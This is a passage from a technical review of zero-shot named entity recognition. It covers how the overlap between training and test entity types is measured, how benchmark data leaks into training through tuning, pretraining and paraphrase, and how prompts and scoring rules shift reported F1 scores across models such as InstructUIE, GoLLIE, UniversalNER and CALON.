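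2. Write down each *s<sub>j</sub>* as many times as type *j* has mentions in the training data.
3. Sort this long list from highest to lowest and keep the first *K* values, *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r<sub>K</sub>*. Golde and colleagues use *K* = 1,000.
4. Take a weighted average in which the value in position *k* has the weight 1/*k*:
$$\text{Familiarity}(t) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k / k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} 1/k}$$

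The Familiarity of a whole test is the plain average over its types.

Suppose the test type is "writer", and the training data has two types. "Author" has a similarity of 0.8 to "writer" and occurs twice. "Person" has a similarity of 0.5 and occurs five times. The sorted list is 0.8, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. With *K* = 4, only the first four values count:

$$\frac{0.8 \cdot 1 + 0.8 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.5 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.5 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4}}{1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4}} = \frac{1.492}{2.083} = 0.72$$

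An unweighted average of the same four values would be 0.65. The weighted average counts the closest training type most heavily, on the assumption that this type helps the model most.

With *K* = 1,000, the first ten positions carry 39% of the total weight and the first hundred carry 69%. Suppose a test type's exact name occurs in training and the next closest types all have a similarity of 0.5. Familiarity is then 0.70 if the exact name has 10 mentions, 0.85 if it has 100, and 1 if it has 1,000. The metric grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of mentions, as F1 did in the experiment, but it stops growing at 1,000 mentions, while the fitted lines for F1 continue to rise.

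### How well Familiarity predicts F1

Golde and colleagues calculated the metric for the same five models. The last column shows, for each model, the correlation between Familiarity and F1 across individual test types.

| Training data | Familiarity | Average F1 | Correlation across test types |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERetrieve | 0.563 | 28.7 | 0.517 |
| LitSet | 0.695 | 38.0 | 0.340 |
| NuNER | 0.893 | 55.1 | 0.299 |
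| Pile-NER | 0.887 | 56.8 | 0.310 |
| AskNews | 0.899 | 58.5 | 0.457 |

The two datasets with low Familiarity produced the two weakest models, but those datasets are also the two that come from knowledge bases, so annotation quality may explain part of the difference. Familiarity hardly varies among the three datasets with GPT-3.5 annotations or built on them, and NuNER ranks above Pile-NER on Familiarity but below it on F1.

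The correlations across types are positive but moderate. Squaring them shows that Familiarity accounts for between 9% and 27% of the variation in F1 in a linear model. Most of the variation between types therefore comes from other factors, such as how clearly a type is defined or how closely the annotators' habits match those in the training data.

The absolute values also depend on the embedding model. NERetrieve's Familiarity is 0.563 with Golde and colleagues' preferred embedding model and 0.883 with DistilBERT, which was not built to compare meanings. NERetrieve ranked last and LitSet second to last with all seven embedding models they tried, and changing *K* from 100 to 10,000 didn't affect the ranking of the datasets. So the metric can rank training sets for a given test, but a value such as 0.88 means little without knowing how it was calculated.

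### Training on close and distant types

A more direct test is to change the types in the training data and measure the effect on F1. Golde and colleagues did this with NuNER and Pile-NER. They sorted the training types by how well they matched the test types, selected small groups with low, medium and high label shift, and removed all other types. They then trained a GLiNER model on each group for 10,000 steps.

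They sorted the training types by similarity to the closest test type and, separately, by entropy. Entropy is low if a training type resembles one or a few test types much more than the rest, and high if it resembles all of them about equally. "Author" would have low entropy because it is far closer to "writer" than to "algorithm" or "cuisine".

The table gives the F1 of each model, with the Familiarity of its training types in brackets.

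| Data | Sorted by | Low shift | Medium shift | High shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuNER | entropy | 45.8 (0.806) | 33.6 (0.630) | 28.0 (0.530) |
| NuNER | closest test type | 42.5 (0.865) | 30.9 (0.637) | 23.7 (0.364) |
| Pile-NER | entropy | 45.8 (0.880) | 30.8 (0.534) | 33.3 (0.596) |
| Pile-NER | closest test type | 43.5 (0.896) | 26.2 (0.551) | 29.8 (0.389) |

For NuNER, F1 falls steadily as the training types become less like the test types, from 45.8 to 28.0 in the entropy version. The paper's text reports this 17.8-point fall as Pile-NER's, but its table shows that it is NuNER's and that Pile-NER's F1 falls by 12.5 points.

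The Pile-NER results don't fall steadily as shift increases. In both versions, the model trained on the high-shift group beat the one trained on the medium group. In the entropy version, this agrees with Familiarity, which is also higher for the high-shift group. The entropy measure may be the problem, because it measures whether a type's similarities are concentrated on a few test types, not whether they are large. In the other version, F1 rose by 3.6 points from the medium to the high-shift group while Familiarity fell from 0.551 to 0.389, so Familiarity ranks the two groups in the wrong order.

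The size of the groups may explain this reversal. Because Pile-NER has relatively few types, Golde and colleagues trained the high-shift model on 5% of them and the other models on only 1% each. For NuNER, they used 0.5% of the types for the low and high groups and 1% for the medium group. They also didn't match the groups by number of mentions, so the amount of training data may differ too. If the greater variety of types caused the reversal, that would support using synthetic data, because it would mean a model can learn more from many distant types than from a few closer ones.

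The low-shift results give some idea of how much coverage contributes. In the entropy version for Pile-NER, training on about 1% of the types gave an F1 of 45.8, four fifths of the 56.8 from the whole dataset, which was trained for six times as many steps. For NuNER, half a percent of the types also gave about four fifths of the full score. But training on the most distant types still gave F1 scores between 23.7 and 33.3, roughly half the full datasets' scores. That half presumably reflects both general skill, such as finding where a name begins and ends, and the ability to match an unfamiliar type name to the text.

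### What the metric leaves out

Familiarity compares names and counts mentions, so it doesn't account for what the model learned before its extraction training. Golde and colleagues give the example of a model that learned in pretraining that Google is a technology company. It may need little or no training on "technology company" to label Google correctly, yet Familiarity would treat the type as new if nothing similar occurred in the extraction data.

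In the SLIMER-IT experiments, all five base models were trained on the same three Italian types, so their Familiarity for the unseen types would be identical. Yet with definitions in the prompt, their scores on those types ranged from 35.2 to 54.7. Familiarity is therefore better suited to comparing training sets for one base model than to comparing models with different pretraining.

It also misses differences in annotation. "Location" has a similarity of 1 to "location", even though CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes use the label for different things. Golde and colleagues acknowledge this limit and also note that a broad training type such as "organization" can cover companies, charities and government agencies, so its name doesn't show how many examples of each the model was trained on. The opposite problem is likely with a schema like BUSTER's. "Buying company" and "selling company" are probably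 close to "company" in an embedding model, but a model trained to find companies must still distinguish the buyer from the seller.

### Removing the test types from the training data

If machine-made types teach transfer, they should still help after researchers remove the test's types from the training data. Golde, Hamborg and Akbik (2024), in *Large-Scale Label Interpretation Learning for Few-Shot Named Entity Recognition*, tested the effect of type variety with Few-NERD, a human-annotated dataset with 66 types. They held out the 16 rarest types and trained models on 3, 5, 10, 30 or 50 of the others, always with 10,000 annotated entities. The models then received one, five or ten examples of each held-out type, so this was not a zero-shot test.

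Going from 3 training types to 50 raised the average F1 on the held-out types by 8.7 points when the labels were ordinary short names, but by only 3.0 points when the labels were random two-character codes. The codes carry no meaning, so those 3.0 points must come from something other than reading labels, such as better recognition of entities in general. The larger gain with real names suggests that training on more types also teaches a model to use the names. Some of that gain may still come from coverage, since 50 types are more likely than three to include close relatives of the held-out ones.

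Golde, Hamborg and Akbik then built LitSet, which originally had about 817,000 different labels from Wikidata. They removed any label that exactly matched a test type, reduced LitSet to the same number of mentions as smaller human-annotated training sets, and compared them in zero-shot tests.

| Test types | Trained on other types from the same dataset | Trained on LitSet |
|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 0.2 | 8.7 |
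| Few-NERD, broad class also in training | 10.6 | 24.3 |
| Few-NERD, broad class new | 5.8 | 3.2 |

The second and third rows describe the human-annotated training set. In the second row, a model may have trained on "actor" and other kinds of person before it has to find a new kind. In the third, it had no types from the same broad class to train on. LitSet helped considerably in two of the three tests, but the scores are low, and the researchers write that completely unseen types remain difficult. They could remove only exact matches for the test types from LitSet, so near-synonyms probably remained, which makes the 3.2 more disappointing.

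In *ZERONER*, Cocchieri, Martínez Galindo and colleagues (2025) also removed close synonyms. They distinguish "soft" zero-shot tests, in which the test types may occur in the synthetic training data, from "hard" ones, in which they may not. To make training data for a hard test, they had Llama 3.1 8B annotate text from the Pile and then grade its own annotations for correctness and completeness. About a quarter of the roughly 350,000 sentences passed. The final dataset has 5,731 types and, like Pile-NER, a long tail, with 1% of the types making up 70% of the mentions.

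Cocchieri and colleagues then excluded every type whose name matched or contained the name of a test type, which would catch a pair such as "art" and "work of art". They also excluded every type whose description was almost identical to that of a test type (a cosine similarity above 0.95), which would catch a pair such as "location" and "place". They trained a small BERT model on the remaining types, using written descriptions instead of names, and tested it on the rarest types in OntoNotes, MedMentions and LegalNER, a dataset of Indian court judgments.

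The small model outperformed every language model in the comparison, all of which had at most 8 billion parameters, by up to 16% in F1. This is the best evidence that machine-made types can teach a model something it can apply to types it hasn't seen. But the larger models had no special training for extraction, and a threshold of 0.95 still allows types that are similar to the test types without being near-copies. On the other hand, Cocchieri and colleagues relabelled the test types as non-entities in the training sentences, which probably lowers the model's score, as in the test by Aly and colleagues.

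### CALON and the missing effect of frequency

The results for CALON, published in October 2026, seem at first to contradict Golde and colleagues. Wang, Xiao and colleagues trained it on 3.1 million examples from 84 sources, including Pile-NER and a large amount of text that a language model wrote and annotated. Every type name in the 15 entity datasets of their test occurs word for word in this training data. They divided the 150 test types into three equal groups by the number of training mentions and calculated the average F1 of each group:

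| Model | Frequent types | Middle group | Rare types | Rank correlation of mentions and F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALON | 61.3 | 54.8 | 58.8 | 0.04 |
| GLiNER2 | 52.0 | 46.7 | 50.6 | 0.01 |
| GNER | 48.7 | 42.7 | 36.1 | 0.21 |
| GoLLIE | 48.4 | 39.5 | 37.9 | 0.16 |

For CALON, the number of mentions has almost no relation to F1. This doesn't refute the finding that overlap raises scores, because Golde and colleagues mainly compared types that occur in training with types that don't, and every type in CALON's test occurs in training. Types in the "rare" group can also have up to 13,400 mentions, about ten times the average for the top 1% in Pile-NER. Any type with at least 1,000 mentions already has the maximum Familiarity of 1.

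Golde and colleagues' slopes predict only a modest difference between the frequent and rare groups. Each frequent type has more than 77,924 mentions, at least 5.8 times as many as any rare type. With a slope of 0.04 to 0.08, the frequent types should score at least 3 to 6 points higher. The actual difference is 2.5 points, and the middle group scores lower than both. So frequency seems to matter less for CALON than the slopes suggest, perhaps because extra mentions add little after the first few thousand, or because the groups differ in difficulty.

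GoLLIE, another model in the table, was not trained on CALON's data, yet its F1 correlates more strongly with the mention counts in that data than CALON's F1 does. Types that are frequent in CALON's data are probably easier for GoLLIE, or frequent in its training data as well. Golde and colleagues' slopes may include some of the same effect.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues also trained CALON on random subsets of its data, each drawn from all 84 sources. Entity F1 rose by about five points as the subset grew from 100,000 to 500,000 examples, and further data brought only small, irregular gains. Larger subsets also meant longer training, and there was only one run per size, but the results are consistent with the idea that more examples of each type help only up to a point.

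CALON's results don't show transfer to unseen types either, because its training data include every type name in the test. Wang, Xiao and colleagues say so, and describe their test as one of transfer to new domains and annotation guidelines. But the domains are only partly new. The researchers combined 40 genres with more than 100 subjects to produce the synthetic texts. The genres include search queries and encyclopedia paragraphs, and the subjects include restaurants, film, music, politics and AI research, so some combinations closely match MIT Restaurant and the CrossNER domains. They did not use test texts to generate the data, and filtered out training texts that largely repeated test sentences.

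Many scores stay low even when the training data includes all of a test's type names. This was true of CrossNER music, GENTLE, a collection of unusual genres, and MeasEval, which covers measurements in scientific papers. CALON's prompts also included a description of each type, yet it scored 72.0 on CrossNER music but only 42.0 on GENTLE and 30.6 on MeasEval.

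## When has the test data already been in training?

Training on the test sentences, or on other annotated examples from the same dataset, gives a model a much bigger advantage than knowing a type's name, because a model that knows only the name still has to find the entities. This can happen in three ways. Developers may have tuned the model on the test dataset's training split. The training mixture may include the test sentences in a dataset with a different name. Or the web text used for pretraining may include a copy of the test set.

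### A released model that isn't the one in the zero-shot table

Wang, Zhou and colleagues held out CrossNER, MIT Movie and MIT Restaurant for InstructUIE's zero-shot results, but trained on 20 entity datasets, including both MIT datasets, for its supervised results. It is unclear from the model card which version can be downloaded, because the card only lists the whole collection of datasets as the source of training and test data. Wang, Xiao and colleagues, who used the model as a baseline for CALON, checked the training configuration published with the code, which includes MIT Movie, MIT Restaurant and CASIE, a dataset of cybersecurity events.

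The scores also show which version it is. The table compares the published results with two later runs of the released model. The CrossNER average for 2023 is calculated from the five published scores.

| InstructUIE | MIT Restaurant | MIT Movie | CrossNER average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, dataset held out | 21.0 | 63.0 | 49.4 |
| Published, dataset in training | 82.6 | 89.0 | not tested |
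| Released model, rerun in 2023 | 82.6 | 89.6 | 50.2 |
| Released model, rerun in 2026 | 80.9 | 52.8 | 48.5 |

On MIT Restaurant, both reruns score about 60 points above the held-out result and close to the version trained on the dataset. CrossNER works as a control because it isn't among the 20 training datasets, and its scores stay within about a point of the published average. Differences in prompts or scoring code are therefore unlikely to explain much of the jump on MIT Restaurant.

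The 2026 score on MIT Movie doesn't fit this pattern, since it is lower than the held-out score. This is probably because the test sets differed. Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested on 1,953 sentences, while Sainz and colleagues list 2,443 for the dataset of that name. If InstructUIE trained on one version of MIT Movie and was tested on another, it had less exposure to the test data than the shared name suggests.

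Zhou and colleagues, who built UniversalNER, did the 2023 rerun. In their table of held-out results, they printed only InstructUIE's CrossNER scores and left its average and its cells for the two MIT datasets blank. They put the MIT scores in a separate table of models trained on those datasets. They don't explain the blanks, but this arrangement keeps readers from mistaking a supervised score for a zero-shot one.

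### How one dataset changes a ranking

Wang, Xiao and colleagues marked the affected scores with a warning but included them in the averages. InstructUIE has the highest average of six models on the two MIT datasets, 66.9, ahead of CALON's 62.3. Replacing InstructUIE's 80.9 on MIT Restaurant with the published held-out score of 21.0 would lower its average to 36.9 and put it last. Using the published held-out scores for both datasets would give it an average of 42.0 and put it fifth. These substitutions are rough because the published scores come from different scoring code.

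The effect is still visible in the average over all 15 entity datasets in the CALON comparison. InstructUIE averages 44.3, level with GoLLIE, but with 21.0 on MIT Restaurant it would average 40.3 and drop to last place, behind GNER.

CASIE has a similar effect on the event results. When models had to find both triggers and their arguments, InstructUIE scored 49.4 on CASIE's arguments and CALON scored 14.9. InstructUIE averaged 14.3 over all seven event datasets and CALON averaged 11.5, but without CASIE, CALON leads by 10.9 to 8.4. InstructUIE's trigger score on CASIE, 67.6, is also almost identical to the 67.8 that Wang, Zhou and colleagues published for a model trained on CASIE.

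None of this makes the released model's scores wrong. According to *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023), exposure to a dataset's test split invalidates an experiment completely, while exposure to its training or development split rules out a zero-shot claim but still allows comparisons with other models developed on the same splits. So it is fair to compare InstructUIE's 80.9 on MIT Restaurant with the 81.0 of BERT-base, which was also trained on that dataset, but not with CALON's 66.5.

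### The same sentences under another name

Comparing dataset names does not catch every overlap. Re-TACRED, for example, is a revised version of the relation dataset TACRED, with corrected labels for the same sentences. GoLLIE was trained on TACRED, but a comparison of names would still count Re-TACRED as held out. Wang, Xiao and colleagues mark GoLLIE's Re-TACRED score as affected by earlier exposure.

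In tests on relations between known entities, GoLLIE scored 20.5 on Re-TACRED, the best of the five baselines, but averaged only 1.2 on the seven other datasets in the group. Familiar sentences may explain much of this gap, but the dataset may instead be easier, since GLiNER2 also scored much higher on Re-TACRED (18.3) than on the rest of the group. With type names alone, GLiNER2 beat GoLLIE by 20.1 to 16.5.

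Several things could explain why the exposure seems to have helped so little. Some of the labels GoLLIE learned are ones that Re-TACRED corrects. Sainz and colleagues had also converted TACRED to a different task, in which the model fills in a list of facts about an entity. They trained on only part of TACRED, and Wang, Xiao and colleagues don't report how many of Re-TACRED's test sentences come from that part. If Re-TACRED kept TACRED's split between training and test data, GoLLIE may never have seen the test sentences.

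The event dataset M2E2 uses the event types of ACE 2005, on which GoLLIE trained, but Wang, Xiao and colleagues report no shared sentences. GoLLIE scored 38.3 on M2E2's triggers, compared with 21.4 for the next best model and 9.2 for CALON. On the six other event datasets, it never scored above 25.5. GoLLIE's advantage was therefore clearer when it had seen the event types in training than when it had seen the sentences, although Wang, Xiao and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. M2E2 can still test whether GoLLIE handles new text, but it can't test transfer to a new schema.

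### Copies in the pretraining data

Developers choose tuning datasets deliberately and usually list them. Pretraining data is much harder to check because it consists of trillions of words, mostly from the web, where copies of test data are easy to find. *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023) notes that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, hosted copies of OntoNotes and CoNLL-2003 even though their licences prohibit this. A developer who avoids the official version of a dataset can still collect such a copy by accident.

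Sainz, Campos and colleagues describe three kinds of exposure, all of which matter for extraction:

- **Guidelines.** The ACE 2005 data requires a licence, but its annotation guidelines are public. A model that has read them may know that pronouns count as persons even if the prompt doesn't mention it.
- **Raw text.** A model may have read the test sentences without their annotations. This is likely for any dataset made from Wikipedia, including CrossNER. Wikipedia's source code also marks links, which often begin and end exactly where an entity does.
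- **Annotations.** The model has read the sentences together with the correct answers.

The clearest evidence of exposure to annotations concerns CoNLL-2003. In *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?* (June 2023), Sainz, Campos and colleagues asked ChatGPT to generate the first examples of the training split, and it produced the correct sentences and labels. It could also generate parts of the development and test splits, including annotation errors such as "China" labelled as a person. By that month, at least three papers had tested ChatGPT or Codex, another closed model, on CoNLL-2003 with few or no examples in the prompt.

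The result for ACE 2005 was less clear. ChatGPT produced the right file format and plausible document identifiers, but the example it generated is not in the dataset. Sainz, Campos and colleagues classify such cases as "suspicious" rather than contaminated. They take the identifiers as a sign that the model was trained on the dataset, but a model could also have learned the format from documentation or code.

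Sainz and colleagues discuss possible contamination in GoLLIE in an appendix. They had no access to the pretraining data of its base model, Code-LLaMA, and were particularly worried about GitHub, where people share both code and test datasets. But their baseline used the same base model, so they argue that contamination can't explain GoLLIE's advantage over the baseline. This is a good but incomplete argument that the gain came from the guidelines. If Code-LLaMA had been trained on a test dataset, a prompt containing that dataset's definitions and example entities might help it recall the answers better than a list of label names would. The argument also doesn't apply to comparisons with models built on other base models, or to the scores themselves.

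It is unknown how much seeing test data during pretraining raises extraction scores. For language models in general, *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compared several ways of measuring contamination on 13 benchmarks and seven models, and found that its effect on scores may be much larger than developers had reported. It also found that the benefit varies with model size.

Seeing test data in pretraining probably raises scores on the seven-dataset test far less than tuning on the dataset does. If pretraining had taught models the annotators' habits as well as tuning does, models not tuned on MIT Restaurant would score much closer to models that were. But an increase of a few points would be hard to notice, and many of the improvements reported for new methods are no larger.

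### Testing a model whose training data is secret

If the pretraining data is public, researchers can search it for the test data. Sainz, Campos and colleagues propose reporting the percentage of the benchmark that appears in it. They searched ROOTS, the corpus behind the BLOOM models, and found only the first sentence of CoNLL-2003 with its annotations.

For a closed model, they suggest using its ability to recite. An example *s* from dataset *d* is extractable if model *m* generates it when the prompt contains the *k* examples immediately before it in the dataset. The degree of contamination is the share of examples for which this works:

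$$C(m, d) = \frac{\text{number of extractable examples in } d}{\text{number of examples in } d}$$

If a model can recite a high share of a dataset's examples, that is strong evidence that it has read the dataset, because nobody could guess hundreds of news sentences word for word. A single recited example is much weaker evidence. The first sentence of CoNLL-2003 is in ROOTS but the rest isn't, so a model trained on ROOTS might recite that sentence without having read the test split. It is therefore more informative that ChatGPT can reproduce test examples and annotation errors than that it can recite the first training sentence. Short queries are also poor evidence, since a model could produce "any restaurants open right now" by chance.

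A low share is weak evidence that a model hasn't benefited from training on a dataset. As far as its configuration shows, the released InstructUIE model trained on the training split of MIT Restaurant but not on the test queries, so it had no test answers to recite. It still scored about 60 points higher than the held-out version, presumably because it had learned how the annotators label restaurant queries. A recitation test on the test split would not have detected this advantage. The result is some evidence against the idea, which Sainz, Campos and colleagues raise as speculation, that a model gains no advantage from training on a dataset it can't recite.

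Contamination can also pass from one model to another. Sainz, Campos and colleagues warn against training small models on the output of a closed model that shows clear signs of contamination. UniversalNER was trained on output from ChatGPT, which can reproduce parts of CoNLL-2003. The effect seems limited, since training UniversalNER on CoNLL-2003 directly still raised its score on that dataset by 21 points.

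Researchers may cause contamination themselves. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues point out in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* that companies improve closed models with user data, which can include test examples that researchers have sent to the model. Even a licensed dataset that was never on the web could leak this way. ChatGPT's published score on CoNLL-2003 rose by almost nine points between two papers in February and May 2023. The cause is unknown, but it could be a leak or a change to the prompt or the model.

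### Filtering out shared word sequences

The usual defence is to delete training texts that overlap with the test data. Wang, Xiao and colleagues do this for CALON by comparing 5-grams, which are sequences of five consecutive words. They delete a training text if the 5-grams it shares with a test sentence make up at least 80% of the 5-grams in either text. Checking both texts matters because a long training document might contain a whole test sentence, in which case the shared 5-grams would be a small part of the document's but all of the sentence's.

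This filter catches exact copies but often misses copies with small edits. Changing one word in the middle of a 20-word sentence alters five of its 16 5-grams. This leaves 69% of them unchanged, so the filter keeps the sentence. The same is true of any sentence shorter than 29 words if the changed word is near the middle.

The filter can't detect copies of test queries shorter than five words. Zhou and colleagues quote one from MIT Restaurant, "any asian cuisine around". This query has four words and therefore no 5-gram, so the filter would miss even an exact copy in the training data. A five-word query has only one 5-gram, so any change to it hides the match.

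*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) warns about altered versions of test sets in training data. *CoreEval* (2025) cites a result in which training on paraphrased test items let a 13-billion-parameter model match GPT-4 on the benchmarks, and string matching did not detect the paraphrases.

*IRC-Bench* (Aperstein, Moran and Apartsin, 2026) gives an idea of how much exact matching can miss. It tests whether a model can identify a person, place or event that a text describes without naming. The researchers had a language model remove the names from the texts, then searched for any remaining names and known aliases, which led them to remove 25 of 25,161 texts (0.10%). When GPT-4o judged a sample of 500 texts, it flagged 6.8% as possibly revealing the name. GPT-4o applied a broader standard and may have been wrong in some cases, but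 the gap between the two rates is large.

CALON's filter also covers only the data its developers collected, not the pretraining data of its base model, Qwen3, or of the larger Qwen model that generated the synthetic training texts. The larger model could have been trained on some test sentences and generated similar ones.

### Comparing texts by meaning

Comparing the embeddings of two texts can reveal paraphrases that share few words, even between four-word queries. CALON's developers did this with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.9, but only to remove repeated texts within each synthetic source. They did not compare the training texts with the test sentences this way, so this step does not prevent test data from leaking into training.

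It would be hard to choose a similarity threshold for detecting leakage with embeddings. The made-up queries "any thai places nearby" and "any greek places nearby" are close in meaning, but one is not necessarily a copy of the other. A low threshold would remove many ordinary restaurant queries from the training data along with copies of the test data, leaving the model less familiar with the domain, while a high one would miss some paraphrases.

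### Checking splits by set intersection

Another check is to list what the training and test data contain and confirm that the lists don't overlap. Aperstein and colleagues divided their 12,337 entities among training, development and test sets, and verified that no entity occurs as an answer in more than one set. A model tuned on the training set therefore can't succeed on the test set by repeating answers it learned in training.

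Such a check only covers the items on the lists. The texts in *IRC-Bench* come from 1,601 interview transcripts, about 16 texts per transcript on average, and each text focuses on one entity. Because the researchers divided the data by entity, one interview can supply both training and test texts, which may mention the same dates, places and events even though the entity lists don't overlap. The lists also don't show what was in a model's pretraining data, though Aperstein and colleagues argue that general knowledge of the entities is part of the task and not a leak.

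Standard entity datasets often fail even this check. In *Random Splitting Negatively Impacts NER Evaluation*, Babl, Hennen and colleagues (2025) examined seven extraction datasets, including CoNLL-2003 and ACE 2005, and found many entities that appear with the same type in both the training and test splits. They trained three kinds of recogniser on five of the datasets, varying the share of training samples that shared an entity with the test set. F1 was 2 to 10% lower on entities the models had not seen in training.

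Their remedy treats a dataset as a network. Each document is a node, and documents that share more entities have stronger connections. An algorithm then divides the network into training, development and test sets of the required sizes while cutting as few of these connections as possible. This removed the overlap between training and test sets in five of the seven datasets and reduced it in the other two, CoNLL-2003 and NYT, both news datasets.

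Babl and colleagues studied splits within a single dataset, but the same problem can occur between datasets. A model tuned on news has learned that "Idaho" is a location and can use that knowledge on a held-out Wikipedia dataset. Researchers could measure this by scoring entities that occur in any of the tuning datasets separately from those that don't. Removing all familiar names from a test would be a mistake, though, because real documents contain them.

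### Tests newer than the model

A test written after a model's training data was collected can't be in that data, and models can score much lower on such tests than on older ones. Sainz, Campos and colleagues quote the programmer Horace He, who found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy programming problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. He considered this strong evidence of contamination, though the sample is small and the newer problems may have been harder.

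The usual extraction tests have no such protection. The MIT datasets date from 2013 and CrossNER from 2020, so they are older than every instruction-tuned extractor compared on them. Writing new tests by hand is expensive, so *CoreEval* proposes rebuilding existing datasets automatically with real-world knowledge.

A test can use new text with a schema that was already in a model's training data. For example, if annotators labelled this month's news under the CoNLL-2003 guidelines, a model trained on CoNLL-2003 would already have learned those labelling rules. Even when the schema is also new, the test is protected from contamination only for models whose training data predates it, and that protection weakens once the test is online or researchers have sent it to a commercial model.

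## How much does a zero-shot score depend on the test and the scoring rule?

A model's zero-shot score on a dataset depends on how researchers write the prompt, which types they ask for and what they count as correct. Each choice can move F1 by several points, and published scores for the same model on the same dataset sometimes differ by dozens of points.

### ChatGPT on MIT Movie

Wang, Zhou and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both tested ChatGPT on the seven-dataset test in 2023:

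| Dataset | In the InstructUIE paper | In the UniversalNER paper |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Movie | 41.0 | 5.3 |
| MIT Restaurant | 37.8 | 32.8 |
| CrossNER AI | 54.4 | 52.4 |
| CrossNER literature | 54.1 | 39.8 |
| CrossNER music | 61.2 | 66.6 |
| CrossNER politics | 59.1 | 68.5 |
| CrossNER science | 63.0 | 67.0 |
| Average | 52.9 | 47.5 |

ChatGPT's two CrossNER averages are almost the same (58.4 and 58.9), although one set of scores is 14 points higher on literature and the other is nine points higher on politics. MIT Movie accounts for most of the gap between the overall averages. UniversalNER-7B's lead on this test would shrink from 5.9 points to 0.5 if the higher set of ChatGPT scores were used.

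The cause of the gap on MIT Movie is unknown. A difference in model versions probably doesn't explain it, because Zhou and colleagues used the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and the InstructUIE paper appeared in April 2023.

The prompt is a more likely cause. Zhou and colleagues took theirs from *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Ye, Chen and colleagues collected many prompts and kept the three that worked best on each dataset, but still found that the models were sensitive to the choice. Their six entity datasets don't include MIT Movie, so the prompt may suit film queries badly. But Wang, Zhou and colleagues don't give their ChatGPT prompt, and it could be a similar one, since several of them also worked on the Ye and Chen paper. Choosing prompts by their scores also requires labelled data, which a customer with a new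 schema wouldn't have.

Span boundaries can't explain the low score, because ChatGPT still gets only 5.9 when Zhou and colleagues give half credit for partial overlap. Capitalization might explain it. *Probing Pre-trained Auto-regressive Language Models for Named Entity Typing and Recognition* (2021) notes that MIT Movie contains only lowercase text. A chat model that finds "tom hanks" in a query may well write "Tom Hanks", which a case-sensitive script would count as wrong even under partial matching. This is only a guess, since neither paper describes how its script treats capitals. Vicuna-13B, an open chat model that Zhou and colleagues also tested, scored between 22 and 27 on the CrossNER domains but 0.9 on MIT Movie and 0.4 on MIT Restaurant, so the problem with short queries may not be limited to ChatGPT or to capitalization.

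### GoLLIE on MIT Restaurant

Sainz and colleagues report that GoLLIE-7B scored 43.4 on MIT Restaurant. When Wang, Xiao and colleagues ran the released model in 2026 for comparison with CALON, it scored 24.2 with type descriptions and 16.8 without them. Both teams list 1,521 test queries, so a change in the test set is unlikely to explain the difference.

The rerun used different prompts, though, with short descriptions and no example mentions. In the developers' ablation, removing those mentions lowered GoLLIE's score by 5.4 points on average. The drop could easily be larger on MIT Restaurant, where a few examples such as "nearby" would correct a wrong idea of what "location" covers. The ablation also used a model trained without example mentions, whereas the rerun used the released model, which had been trained with them.

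GoLLIE's scores on the other six datasets also fell, by 5 to 11 points, and its average across all seven dropped from 58.4 to 48.6. The missing mentions probably explain a large part of this. The wording of the descriptions and the scoring code may explain some of the rest, and MIT Movie had a different number of test queries. Running the released model with its original prompts under the new scoring code would separate the effects of the prompt and the scoring, but Wang, Xiao and colleagues don't report doing this.

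Scores can fall or rise when other researchers rerun a test. GNER-7B averages 66.1 on the seven datasets in *Rethinking Negative Instances for Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2024), the paper that introduced it, and 59.5 in the CALON comparison. GLiNER2 averages 59.0 on CrossNER in its developers' paper, *GLiNER2* (2025), and 62.4 in the CALON comparison. Given only type names, GLiNER2 averages 58.7 in the CALON comparison, nearly its original score, although the two tests may have used different model sizes.

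### One type at a time or the whole schema

UniversalNER answers a separate question about each entity type. Zhou and colleagues also trained a version that lists the entities of all types in one answer, and it scored 3.3 points lower on average. They suggest that handling many types at once spreads a model's attention too thinly.

Asking about each type in a separate question, however, means the model can return the same name as both a "person" and a "scientist", and in CrossNER at least one of those answers is wrong. CALON avoids this by scoring all the types against each other for each span, along with the option that the span is not an entity. When Wang, Xiao and colleagues had CALON score each type independently, its average entity F1 fell from 61.5 to 53.4, the largest drop in their entity ablations.

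These results are compatible because UniversalNER generates its answers as text and CALON doesn't. For CALON, a longer schema adds candidates to compare but no text to generate. The better format therefore depends on the model, and a test that uses one format for every model may put some at a disadvantage.

### Types that don't occur in the text

In the CALON comparison, every model receives the full schema for every sentence, including types that don't occur in that sentence. *NERetrieve* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with an easier set-up. Each prompt listed only the types present in the paragraph and one random absent type. For a paragraph that mentions a forest and a protected area, the prompt might ask for forests, protected areas and lighthouses.

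The score can depend heavily on how many absent entity types the prompt lists. Suppose a model finds both entities in a typical MIT Movie query but also returns a wrong phrase for one absent type in ten. With the full schema, about ten types are absent, so the model makes about one false prediction per query and its F1 is 0.80. With only one absent type in the prompt, it makes one false prediction per ten queries and its F1 is 0.98. The second score is of little use to a customer who doesn't know in advance which types a text contains.

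A prompt can also make it clearer that a type may be absent. One prompt in *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (2023) lists all seven entity types of ACE 2005 and shows the model an answer with "None" after several of them.

Asking a model for every type in the schema is fair only if the annotators looked for every type in every text. In *NERdME* (2026), a dataset for finding research artefacts in code repositories, they didn't, so a model would lose points for correctly finding a conference in a sentence where nobody labelled conferences. *NERdME* therefore evaluates each type separately.

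### Dropped and renamed labels

Two papers can report scores on a dataset with the same name but use different schemas. CrossNER AI has 14 types in the InstructUIE and CALON papers but 13 in the UniversalNER paper, which also uses one fewer type for each of the other four CrossNER domains. UniversalNER excludes catch-all labels because datasets use them inconsistently, so the missing type is presumably "miscellaneous".

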